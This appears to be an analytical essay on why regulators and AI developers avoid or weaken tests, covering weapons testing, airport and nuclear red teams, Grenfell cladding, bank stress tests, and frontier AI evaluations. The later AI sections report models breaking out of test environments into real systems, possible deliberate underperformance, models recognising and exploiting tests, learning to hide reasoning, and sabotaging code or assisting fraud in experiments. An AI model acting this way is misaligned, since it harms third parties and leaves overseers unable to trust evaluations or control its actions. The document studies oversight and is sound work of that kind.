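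Congress has resisted. In December 2025 it required the defence secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job. It also barred him until September 2027 from cutting seven of the office's testing programmes without giving Congress a plan and 30 days' notice, and told the director to report on tests of the command system for homeland missile defence. The House's 2027 defence bill has a section on DOT&E's deputy directors, according to the bill tracker BillSponsor, but Congress had not enacted a defence bill for that year by July 2026 (Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026)).

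### Secrecy after the test

On 30 July 2026 DOT&E removed the public links to 25 years of its annual reports. The Pentagon called this "a proactive measure" to strengthen security, according to the watchdog group POGO. POGO found the files still on the department's website on 17 August and published its own copies. An official said foreign adversaries could use AI to combine such reports into detailed profiles of American weaknesses, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

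That is a reasonable concern about recent reports, but removing links does little to protect old reports that anyone could have downloaded for years. The law already lets DOT&E put sensitive findings in a classified version, as long as it also gives Congress an unclassified one. The Pentagon had taken the reports off its website once before, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Tom Christie, who then directed the office, recalled the thinking as "why advertise that our weapons don't work".

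The services still have to worry about Congress, which controls their funding and continues to receive the reports hidden from the public. But the public will find it harder to tell whether anyone has fixed the faults.

### Testing military AI

The American system of checks depends on a weapon having a finished design and a production run that Congress can delay. AI software fits this system poorly because a developer can retrain a model after its test and send the new version to every unit at once. A model that recognised vehicles in one desert may also fail in a forest, or when an enemy changes its camouflage. Testers therefore need to retest the software throughout its life.

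In December 2025 Congress created an alternative testing route for software. Other new systems reach troops through a fast-track process called the middle tier of acquisition. Scanlon (2026) reports in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* that Congress gave DOT&E $10.6 million in 2024 to oversee more of these fast-track projects, but that only 15 of roughly 110 were on its oversight list by February 2026. DOT&E staff told the GAO that the services might use the fast track to avoid some operational and live-fire tests. They were describing a risk rather than a proven case, and a service may choose the fast track simply because it needs the equipment soon.

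A Senate bill would let the Pentagon create a new command for robotic and autonomous systems. Its commander would become the main authority for testing those systems in the field, according to PolicyRisk. Specialists might design better tests than officers who know little about AI. But the command would also be judging the systems it was created to promote, much as the Bureau of Ordnance judged its own torpedo.

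## Why would a regulator not want a test result?

Unlike the Bureau of Ordnance, a regulator usually has no product of its own, but it has approved other people's. When an approved product fails a test, the failure is also evidence that the regulator was wrong to approve it. The regulator may then have to order a recall, close a plant or rescue a bank, even if it lacks the money, legal power or political support to do so.

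Suppose an agency has approved the delivery van and could now run the angled crash test itself. As in the earlier examples, the anchor has a 20% chance of being weak, and a weak anchor left in place has a 30% chance of coming to light. The agency's losses are points of public blame: 20 for admitting that it approved an unsafe van, 100 for a scandal if it had never checked, and 160 for a scandal if it had known.

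| What the agency does | Expected blame |
|---|---|
| Does not test | 0.2 × 0.3 × 100 = 6 |
| Tests, admits any failure and gets the van repaired | 0.2 × 20 = 4 |
| Tests, cannot get the van repaired and keeps quiet | 0.2 × 0.3 × 160 = 9.6 |

With these invented numbers, embarrassment alone does not stop the agency from testing. But if forcing the maker to repair the van would lose the agency more than 10 further points, through lobbying, lawsuits or budget disputes, the agency is better off not testing. An agency that has no way to get the van repaired is also better off not testing.

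### The airport red team

In 1990, after the bombing of Pan Am Flight 103, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a red team of four to eight agents to test airport security in secret. Airlines were then responsible for screening passengers and bags, and hired contractors to do it. The FAA's field offices also tested the screeners, but put imitation explosives in uncluttered bags, where an X-ray operator could easily see them. The FAA used these tests in its system of penalties and had designed them with "fairness" to the airlines in mind. The red team hid its devices among other objects, as a terrorist would.

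At Frankfurt in 1996, the red team put 13 suitcases with imitation bombs through checked-bag screening, and the screeners missed every one. The FAA paused the tests to give the US airlines time to improve. When it resumed a few months later, the screeners missed another 18, and the FAA stopped after 31 of a planned 60 tests.

Bogdan Dzakovic, who had led red team missions for the FAA, alleged after the attacks of September 2001 that managers had suppressed the results to protect the airlines. The U.S. Office of Special Counsel (2003), which handles disclosures by federal whistle-blowers, had the transport department investigate. The department's inspector general agreed that the FAA had grossly mismanaged the red team and endangered the public, but did not find a deliberate cover-up. FAA headquarters received the team's reports but did not track whether anyone fixed the problems. It sent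 some airlines letters of correction and fined others, but did not routinely share the letters with the field offices that were supposed to follow up.

Several facts count against suppression. The red team kept running all its main types of test despite high failure rates. In 1999 its manager told agents to contact airports before testing explosives-detection machines, because, he said, agents had been arriving to find machines out of order. The advance notice looks suspicious, but the failure rate rose slightly afterwards. The FAA had also expected bad results from the Frankfurt tests, which it ordered to show Congress that it needed money for better machines.

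The inquiry had weaknesses. Dzakovic complained that the team never rechecked airports that had done badly, and the inspector general answered that this was not the team's job. The inspector general based that answer on testimony from the two managers Dzakovic had accused and on a document one of them had written. Another witness withdrew, citing fear of retaliation. Even so, the record fits bad management better than fear of embarrassment, and at Frankfurt the problem was a lack of money for equipment. The FAA's easy field tests come closer to test avoidance, although an airline facing a fine could reasonably ask for a standard procedure.

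### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines the strength of attack that American nuclear plants must be able to stop. From 1991 it tested plants with mock attacks, in which a team supplied by the plant's owner tried to get past the guards to vital equipment while NRC staff and contractors watched.

By 1998 the NRC had visited 57 of the 68 sites and found weaknesses at 27, or 47%. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* counts all 27 as plants that failed to stop the attackers from causing a simulated meltdown, which is probably too many. The NRC (1999) told Congress in a letter that only some of the weaknesses involved attackers reaching vital equipment, and that the exercises ignored anything the reactor's operators might do to prevent a meltdown. But the NRC specialist David Orrik told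 the Los Angeles Times (*U.S. Drops Anti-Terrorist Tests at Nuclear Plants*) that the attackers at one reactor simulated enough sabotage to melt the core.

The exercises also favoured the plants. Owners could use more guards than their security plans specified, and the GAO later documented improvements that plants made before the mock attackers arrived.

The NRC cancelled the programme in 1998, with 11 sites left to visit. It told Congress that its resources were declining and that it wanted to reduce unnecessary burdens on the plants. These two reasons overlap, because the NRC recovers nearly all of its budget from fees it charges licensees. Senior managers made the decision as part of the annual budget, and nobody pointed it out to the commissioners before they voted. Staff filed two formal dissents, and some of the agency's security experts accused it of giving in to industry pressure.

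The NRC reversed the decision after it drew publicity. The National Security Council criticised it, according to Nuclear Engineering International, and on 10 November the NRC's chairman, Shirley Jackson, ordered the exercises to resume immediately (NRC, 1998). She also promised to re-examine the programme to meet some of the industry's concerns.

The clearest evidence of the NRC's stake in its own approvals comes from the panel it appointed to consider the dissents. The NRC had approved each plant's security plan, and inspectors mostly checked whether the plant was following it. The *Ad-Hoc Review Panel Report on the Differing Professional View* acknowledged that a plant could follow its plan completely and still be unable to stop the attack it was supposed to stop. For this reason the NRC had not cited any of the 27 plants for a violation. Their owners fixed the weaknesses, but the dissenters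 regarded the extra measures as voluntary, and one dissenter said that some plants later dropped them.

The panel told the NRC to resolve the conflict between the plans it had approved and its standard. It also recommended suspending the mock attacks until then, because the repairs might amount to new demands on existing plants, which the NRC must justify under a separate rule. That legal concern was legitimate, but suspending the exercises would also have cut off evidence that the approved plans were inadequate. NRC staff had been describing the same conflict since at least 1991. The panel wrote after the cancellation, so its reasoning can't explain the original decision. The record supports money and industry pressure as the reasons. The director responsible accepted the panel's other advice but kept the exercises.

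The resumed exercises were harder in one respect. NRC staff explained in the *Briefing on Safeguards Performance Assessment* (1999) that plants could now use only the guards promised in their plans. Back-up guards had to respond from wherever they were when the attack began, even if that was the cafeteria.

The NRC suspended the exercises after the attacks of September 2001, then resumed them. The Energy Policy Act of 2005 made them mandatory and required the NRC to report the results to Congress every year. Plants now face a mock attack every three years instead of every eight, and about 5% fail, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The drop from 47% exaggerates the improvement, since the earlier figure included lesser weaknesses. Plants also know in advance when the attack will come. One year's tests produced 64 successful defences and a single failure, but the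 Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear inSecurity* points out that the NRC had given the plant that failed more than a month's notice. Both groups, which campaign on nuclear risks, have accused the NRC of loosening its standards again.

### The cladding test of 2001

Some aluminium cladding panels have a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely. In 2001 the Building Research Establishment (BRE), a former government laboratory, tested a wall covered in such panels for the British government department in charge of building regulations. The fire exceeded the test's temperature limit within three minutes. After five minutes the flames were 20 metres high, about twice the height of the test rig, and staff put the fire out within the next minute.

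The surface of the panels nevertheless met a standard called Class 0, which the department's guidance recommended for the outside of tall buildings. The standard measured how flames spread across a surface, not whether the whole panel would burn. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* (2024) adds that, in the same research, BRE tested 11 products sold as Class 0, and seven did not meet even that standard.

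BRE reported in September 2002 that the aluminium panels were among the worst performers in some tests, and suggested that the guidance might need further consideration. The department did not publish the results, warn the industry that products were failing to meet their stated class, or remove Class 0 from the guidance. In June 2017 a fire spread up similar panels on Grenfell Tower in London and killed 72 people. According to BBC News' *Grenfell Tower*, the public learned of the 2001 test only when the BBC revealed it several years after the fire.

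The Inquiry considered whether officials had failed to read the research carefully, had read it without understanding how serious it was, or had understood it and suppressed it. It found no evidence of a deliberate decision to ignore the danger, and concluded that the department had shelved the results and then forgotten them. It also blamed BRE, whose scientists thought the panels unsuitable for tall buildings but did not formally tell the department.

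The department had earlier decisions to defend. In 1991 a fire spread up all 11 storeys of Knowsley Heights, a block near Liverpool that had received its cladding under a government pilot scheme. Other blocks were getting similar cladding, and an internal note records that the department's press office asked staff to "play down the issue of the fire". In 1999, after a fatal fire in Scotland, a parliamentary committee recommended that all cladding should either be non-combustible or pass a full-scale test. The department kept Class 0, and its officials left the part about non-combustible cladding out of their advice to the minister. Changing the guidance after BRE's test would have meant admitting that the committee had been right.

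The Inquiry was willing to infer suppression when the documents supported it. BRE had investigated the Scottish fire and told the local council that the panels were most unlikely ever to have met Class 0. BRE's later report to the department omitted every reference to the standard. The Inquiry thought this was probably deliberate, though it could not establish who was responsible or why. The Inquiry's refusal to draw the same conclusion about the 2001 test therefore deserves some weight.

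Some evidence also suggests that the department was concerned for the industry. In 2002 it had to choose a European class to list alongside Class 0 in the guidance. A stricter class would have excluded more products, and the Inquiry described the looser one as a compromise between fire safety and avoiding distortion of the market. The official in charge denied that industry resistance had influenced him.

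### The European bank test of 2010

In a bank stress test, supervisors imagine a recession, estimate each bank's losses, and check whether it would have enough capital left. In July 2010, when investors were worried that Greece and other governments might not repay their debts, the Committee of European Banking Supervisors (CEBS) published results for 91 banks holding 65% of the European Union's banking assets. To pass, a bank had to finish with core capital of at least 6% of its risk-adjusted assets. Seven banks failed, with a combined capital shortfall of only €3.5 billion.

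CEBS's *Aggregate outcome of the 2010 EU wide stress test exercise* (2010) sets out the assumptions that produced this result. In the "adverse" scenario, the EU's economy did not grow in 2010 and shrank by 0.4% in 2011, whereas it had shrunk by 4.2% in 2009. The test did not directly examine whether banks could run out of cash, and it excluded the possibility of a government default, which investors feared most.

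In the scenario, Greek government bonds lost 23.1% of their value and Irish government bonds lost 12.8%. But banks had to apply these losses only to bonds in their trading books, which hold assets they intend to sell. A bank with €1 billion of Greek bonds in its trading book and €9 billion elsewhere would record a loss of €231 million. Applying the markdown to all €10 billion would have raised the loss to €2.31 billion.

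The banks' capital included €169.6 billion of government support. CEBS defended counting this support on the grounds that it would outlast the two years of the test. Banks could also count capital they had announced plans to raise. RTÉ reported that Allied Irish Banks passed on the assumption that it would complete its plan to raise €7.4 billion by the end of the year. It cleared the pass mark by €352 million and Bank of Ireland by €933 million, according to The Irish Times. Four months later, the Irish government accepted an international rescue, largely because of the cost of supporting its banks.

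CEBS said it excluded default because it estimated risk from market interest rates. That is unlikely to have been the only reason. European governments were trying to persuade investors that no member would default, and an official test that assumed a default would have undermined that effort. Fear of panic is therefore a likely motive, though CEBS's account doesn't mention it. Bad results could also have cast doubt on national supervisors' own approvals. Most of the large cross-border banks calculated their losses with their own models, and the supervisors who had overseen those banks for years were the first to check the figures.

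CEBS did not conceal how lenient the test was. It listed the assumptions, warned against complacency and welcomed the publication of each bank's holdings of government debt, which let outsiders repeat the calculation with a government default included. A supervisor trying only to hide weak banks would not have welcomed the publication of those figures.

### Does a ready remedy make regulators look harder?

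The United States had tested its 19 largest banks a year earlier and found that 10 of them needed a total of $75 billion in new capital, according to InvestmentNews' *Bernanke* (2009). The authorities published the results even though some observers had warned that this might backfire. In a 2010 speech reproduced by the Bank for International Settlements, Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke argued that disclosure was an important reason for the test's success. Outsiders could check the findings, and nearly all the banks that fell short raised capital from private investors.

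A bank that could not raise the capital itself could get it from a Treasury programme. The Federal Reserve governor Daniel Tarullo explained in a speech published by ForexLive that supervisors ran the test to find out how much each bank might need. The authorities could therefore use a bad result to decide how large the remedy should be. In Europe, banks that failed had to agree a plan with their national supervisors, and the Irish government, which investors already doubted, might have had to cover any shortfall in Ireland.

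This comparison can't show that the promise of capital made the American test more demanding. The two tests examined different banks at different stages of the crisis, and European governments had already put large sums into their banks. Bernanke was also defending his own programme, and an improving economy may have helped the American banks raise money.

The FAA's conduct at Frankfurt is similar evidence on a smaller scale. The agency ordered a test it expected the screeners to fail, at a time when a failure would help it buy better machines. But it may have ordered the test because it had already decided to deal with the problem. If so, giving a reluctant regulator a remedy might not make it search any harder for failures.

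The NRC, by contrast, could not cite a plant for losing a mock battle if the plant had followed its approved plan. A legal power to demand action, like the FDA's power to require trials of approved drugs, would have given the results more force. In 1999 an NRC task force proposed a rule requiring plants to run regular exercises and fix any weaknesses the exercises revealed.

The cladding case suggests that having a remedy available is not enough. The department could have amended its guidance at any time, at little cost to itself, and kept dangerous panels off new buildings. Dealing with towers that already had them would have been much more expensive, which might have discouraged officials from pursuing the matter. But if the Inquiry is right, they never weighed that cost, because nobody recognised that the test result meant a remedy was needed.

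Making someone responsible for each result can prevent that, but it may also make agencies prefer easier tests. After September 2001, the new Transportation Security Administration took over airport screening from the airlines. It promised to give screeners immediate feedback from covert tests and to track every recommendation until officials responded. Dzakovic conceded that the agency was good at passing on results, but thought its tests had become more like audits than attacks.

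## What do AI developers test, and what do they leave untested?

An AI developer usually writes the tests for its own model, runs most of them, and judges the results against a policy it also wrote. A drug company designs its own trials too, but a regulator decides whether the results are good enough. Laws now require some testing of AI models, yet most of the industry's risk management was still voluntary in early 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

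### How Anthropic tests a model

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a useful example because it publishes long accounts of its tests and has let outsiders criticise them. Its testers measure the models' dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons or speeding up AI research. They also look for bad tendencies, such as deceiving users or sabotaging work, and check whether the safeguards work. These safeguards include training the model to refuse dangerous requests and using separate filters, called classifiers, to block them.

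Testers need a version of the model without its safeguards to measure a dangerous ability, because a refusal would hide what the model can do. They also have to test the finished product with its safeguards on to learn what a criminal could get from it.

Testing begins before training ends, on saved versions of the model called checkpoints. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, describes using them to check whether the model was doing badly on purpose. Another model graded records of the tests, and Anthropic read the suspicious ones. It also examined cases in which later checkpoints scored much worse than earlier ones. Anthropic found no deliberate underperformance but acknowledged that such a check could easily miss a subtle case.

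Outsiders do some of the testing work. Contractors build test environments, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models for dangerous abilities. METR, a US nonprofit, tests models and reviews developers' arguments that the models are safe. Much of this happens shortly before release. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, argues that this is too late, because a misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developer did not intend) could do harm during training or internal tests (Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a review done before staff start using a model.

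When a developer releases a model, it reports its tests in a system card. Anthropic also publishes periodic risk reports, in which it assesses the danger from all its models together, including some it has not released. The August 2026 report is 186 pages long and covers February to July, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

### Why weak elicitation can pay

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's own policy, or a law, requires stronger safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 twelve companies published or updated policies for managing the risks of their most capable models. A result above a threshold can lead to months of extra work or a delayed launch, so the developer has a financial reason to want a result below it.

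Suppose a policy requires stronger safeguards once a model completes half of a set of hacking tasks. The model has a 15% chance of completing each task on any one try. If the testers allow one try per task, it will score about 15%. If they allow ten independent tries, it will score about 80%, because the chance of failing all ten is 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%. Both scores are accurate, but a real attacker can keep trying. If the safeguards would cost $50 million, the developer avoids that cost by allowing only one try, and also spends less on computing.

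The same developer wants the highest possible score when it tests a skill that customers will pay for. Outsiders could therefore look for weak elicitation by comparing the effort behind different tests. If a system card stated the number of tries, the tools and the hours of preparation behind both the coding score and the hacking score, the developer would need to explain any large difference in effort.

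A policy can remove much of the incentive to run weak tests by requiring safeguards unless tests rule the danger out. A weak test then does little for the developer, provided somebody checks whether it was strong enough to rule the danger out. Some developers have added safeguards on this basis despite the expense. According to Bengio and colleagues, several released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

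A threshold can also be too easy to meet. In its risk management framework of August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI accepted a dishonesty rate of up to 50% on MASK, a test of whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. The company reported a rate of 43% in its model card for Grok 4. DeMarzo and colleagues deduced that sellers have an incentive to set a low pass mark for product certificates. That incentive is at least as strong when no outsider has to approve the mark.

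Developers can also change their thresholds. Anthropic's August report lists revisions to its thresholds for AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, made since its previous report in February. Sometimes a revision is necessary because the old wording turned out to be vague, but a developer that revises a threshold as its models get close to it will have trouble proving that this was the reason.

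In February Anthropic had also dropped its commitments to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has defended the change as necessary for flexibility. The change weakened the policy, but it also made a bad result less damaging to the company and so reduced the incentive to avoid one.

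### What different developers report

*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) compared what developers had published about tests for dangerous abilities and tests of safeguards. The table adds xAI's model card for Grok 4 and the list of companies that took part in a METR pilot study in early 2026.

| Developer and model | What the developer reported | In METR's 2026 pilot |
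|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 | Results with and without safeguards | Yes |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.5 | Dangerous abilities, using a version that rarely refused | Yes |
| Google, Gemini 1.5 | Results with safeguards only, with little detail | Yes |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 | A general statement that it had found no meaningful extra danger | Yes |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Scores for dangerous knowledge and refusals | No |
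| Alibaba, Qwen-2.5 | Basic results with safeguards only | No |
| DeepSeek, R1 | No safety tests | No |

These models are old, and some of the gaps have closed. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 covered both dangerous abilities and safeguards. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, added safety tests to its R1 paper after peer review. *Nature* published that version in September 2025, eight months after the model's release.

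To show why both kinds of result matter, Bowen and colleagues also tested four models on questions about chemistry relevant to weapons, then on the same questions rewritten as dangerous requests. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 each answered 70–75% of the original questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. The knowledge scores alone would have made the two models look equally risky.

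Developers sometimes run tests without reporting the results. Meta stated that it had tested Llama 3.1 for help with weapons, but it did not publish the scores. Some omissions also did nothing to flatter the developer. Anthropic left out tests of its safeguards that could have shown they worked. This looks more like the lack of a common standard than an attempt by each company to hide its worst figure.

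Developers have published several system cards late. OpenAI launched deep research, its research tool, in February 2025, about three weeks before publishing the card. In April it released GPT-4.1 without a card, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model. Google took about three weeks to publish a card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it had first released as an experimental version. The card for Grok 4 appeared six weeks after the model. The developer of a model with a late card may have finished its tests on time, but customers have to decide whether to use the model before they can read about the tests.

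### Days instead of weeks

When a launch date is fixed, the tests have to fit into whatever time is left. *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (Financial Times, 2025) reported that some testers were getting only days with new OpenAI models, compared with six months for GPT-4. One GPT-4 tester said some of the model's dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI said automation had made its testing more efficient. In the summer of 2026, outside testers told Axios that some of them were getting days instead of weeks. They often share a single connection to the model and reach its usage cap before they can finish a thorough evaluation.

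A test with few runs can miss a serious problem. When AISI tested Claude Mythos 5 in 2026, the model took actions outside the limits of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). If AISI had done only five runs, each with the same risk, it would have had a 31% chance of seeing no such actions.

METR's test of Mythos 5 before the model's release in June 2026 shows the limits of a quick evaluation. METR (2026) gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks to try to find an upper limit on its ability. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model tested by METR had solved before. METR could not set a limit from these tasks and said it would need more hard ones. It still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because Anthropic had shared a little extra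 evidence that progress was roughly on trend.

Hard tests are expensive to build. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a customer wanted a hacking test that requires models to find serious unpublished flaws. To build it responsibly, he would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty tasks would cost $1 million to $2 million, which is a lot for a small evaluator but very little for a leading developer.

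Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, thinks tests are short and access is limited because companies let outsiders in voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side". An evaluator that embarrasses a developer risks getting less access to the next model. But a developer racing to launch would also shorten the tests, even if it didn't fear the results, and public information doesn't show which motive applied to any particular launch.

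### What happens when the tests run out

A test on which a model gets nearly everything right can't show how much more the model could do. In November 2025 Anthropic wrote in a system card that all its tests of AI research ability were close to this point. The researcher Hjalmar Wijk, in comments reposted by the forum user wunan, said the card gave very little evidence against a dramatic speed-up in research. Anthropic also reported in the card that Claude's heaviest users at the company typically thought it doubled their output. Wijk suspected they were exaggerating, in which case their estimates weren't reliable evidence either.

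Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 relied partly on another staff survey. METR (2026) criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but it based this on other evidence that had appeared since, and would probably have disagreed if it had only had the report's evidence.

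Anthropic's August report rated the risk of harm from misaligned models as low, up from very low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of its safeguards or the training meant to make the models behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

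Anthropic's internal version of the report contained examples that it had left out of the public one. These led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was brief and based only on the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed

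METR's November assessment was much more thorough. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic had let METR staff work at the company since 12 August, and over eleven weeks they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staff numbers. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

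METR's main finding was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Part of the evidence was an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores for Anthropic's models on this index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Scores for all developers' models together were rising 1.4 times as fast. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

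Readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is believable, since details of how a company trains models faster are valuable to its rivals. Anthropic also let METR publish its main conclusions, some of them unwelcome, and a list of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Redactions mattered much less in METR's earlier pilot. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from exceptions it notes, no participating company removed anything important to METR's conclusions.

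Anthropic's own wording in August is more awkward than the redactions, which concern evidence that METR saw. Its public report acknowledged a large speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. The public sentence fairly stated the central estimate but omitted that Anthropic thought the speed-up might already exceed two. The estimate was too uncertain to show whether it did.

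The difference mattered because Anthropic's policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and wrote that the threshold for dramatic acceleration appeared to have been passed (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). On 10 November, five days after METR's report, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

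The sequence of events fits an incentive to read a borderline result generously, but Anthropic's other conduct doesn't fit concealment well. In September, Amodei had publicly named the acceleration as his first concern and called on the industry to slow down. The company also gave METR the private report and the figures METR used to calculate 1.97.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to the companies to act as a check. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw its access. These are good reasons not to treat METR as an auditor, though it has repeatedly published criticism that must have been unwelcome to Anthropic. The Japanese journalist Kanehiro Akinai (2026) reports that on 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff would get nearly the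 same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors, and that the company would have no veto over their risk analysis.

### When models left the test environment

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a safety test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Over the next two months, other developers disclosed similar incidents. The disclosures are the best evidence against the claim that developers generally conceal failures, since a company afraid of bad press might have kept quiet. But several of the incidents came to light only because outsiders were involved.

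| Incident | Who found it or could have exposed it | How it became public |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models break into Hugging Face | The victim was another company | OpenAI published an account on 21 July |
| Claude models enter real systems in three cases | Anthropic, by searching its own records | Anthropic announced the cases on 30 July |
| Claude Mythos 5 acts against real people and organisations | AISI, during its own test | AISI published a report on 4 August |
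| A Claude model enters a real system in January | Anthropic, while collecting records for METR in August | Anthropic described it in September |

OpenAI could hardly have kept the Hugging Face break-in secret, since Hugging Face had its own records and reasons to speak. Anthropic's first three cases are closer to voluntary disclosure, because Anthropic found them by searching about 141,000 test records and no outsider appears to have known about them. But it announced them nine days after OpenAI's account, when any careful developer would have been checking for something similar.

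That search missed a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff found another set of records from tests with internet access while gathering material for METR. One record showed an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 entering a real system in January, about seven months before the discovery. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious. Expecting an outside reader had led Anthropic to look more carefully than it had on its own.

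All four incidents happened in environments built by the same contractor. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. In a letter to Congress, Anthropic attributed the incidents to this error rather than to misaligned goals. It later retreated from that position, and Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the matter better, according to Mowshowitz. By 31 August, Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task (Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026)). It pointed out that earlier system cards had described both faults.

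AISI's test was different because the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that when AISI replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. The excuse that the model thought everything was a simulation is therefore weaker here.

Google and Meta confirmed in August and September that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN and The Indian Express. A developer that has announced no such incident may have had none, or may not have looked for one. A company that keeps records of its tests can search them with fairly little work, and after July 2026 every developer had been warned.

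X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded on 18 August by saying it would slow its development of new models while it rebuilt its research and training systems. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. This incident seems to have involved no outside victim, so OpenAI probably had more choice about making it public than it had with Hugging Face. The pause is good evidence that the company will sometimes act on a bad result even when doing so delays its own work. But the pause came two months after a public scandal, so it may be weak evidence of how OpenAI would have behaved without one.

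Other disclosures came without a scandal to prompt them. In its August report, Anthropic revealed that a classifier meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months. It also admitted that agents with access to sensitive resources had once run without monitoring. Anthropic had repeatedly let models' written reasoning affect their grades during training, which can teach a model to hide what it is thinking (Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*). *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, by researchers from Anthropic and elsewhere, describes leading models sabotaging code and assisting fraud in experiments (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026).

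### Other explanations for the gaps

Immature methods explain much of the missing testing. METR had every reason to find the limits of Mythos 5 and couldn't either, so a developer with the same difficulty isn't necessarily avoiding anything. But Anthropic knew in November 2025 that its research tests were nearly exhausted, and its best ones had still reached their limit by August 2026. More money might have produced harder tests sooner. Immature methods also don't explain why a developer would give an outside tester four days instead of four weeks.

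Bengio and colleagues report that models now recognise tests more often and exploit loopholes in them, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. METR (2026) warned in March that this might have weakened Anthropic's alignment tests of Claude Opus 4.6, and those tests had also missed some minor misbehaviour. This problem could justify dropping a test, but not reporting a good score from it without mentioning the problem. Anthropic's August report lists the problem among the limitations.

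Some tests are too dangerous to run realistically. Testers can't responsibly let novices make a biological weapon to find out whether a model helps them, so they rely on written questions and harmless substitutes, much as drug companies measure blood pressure instead of counting strokes. The incidents of 2026 showed that hacking tests can also harm people who have no part in them. AISI no longer allows internet access by default in its hacking tests, which makes them safer but less like real criminal use.

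Developers can also reasonably keep test questions and methods secret, since a detailed description of a successful attack could help an attacker. This risk can justify leaving a procedure out of a system card, but not leaving out whether a test took place, how long it lasted, or whether the safeguards were on.

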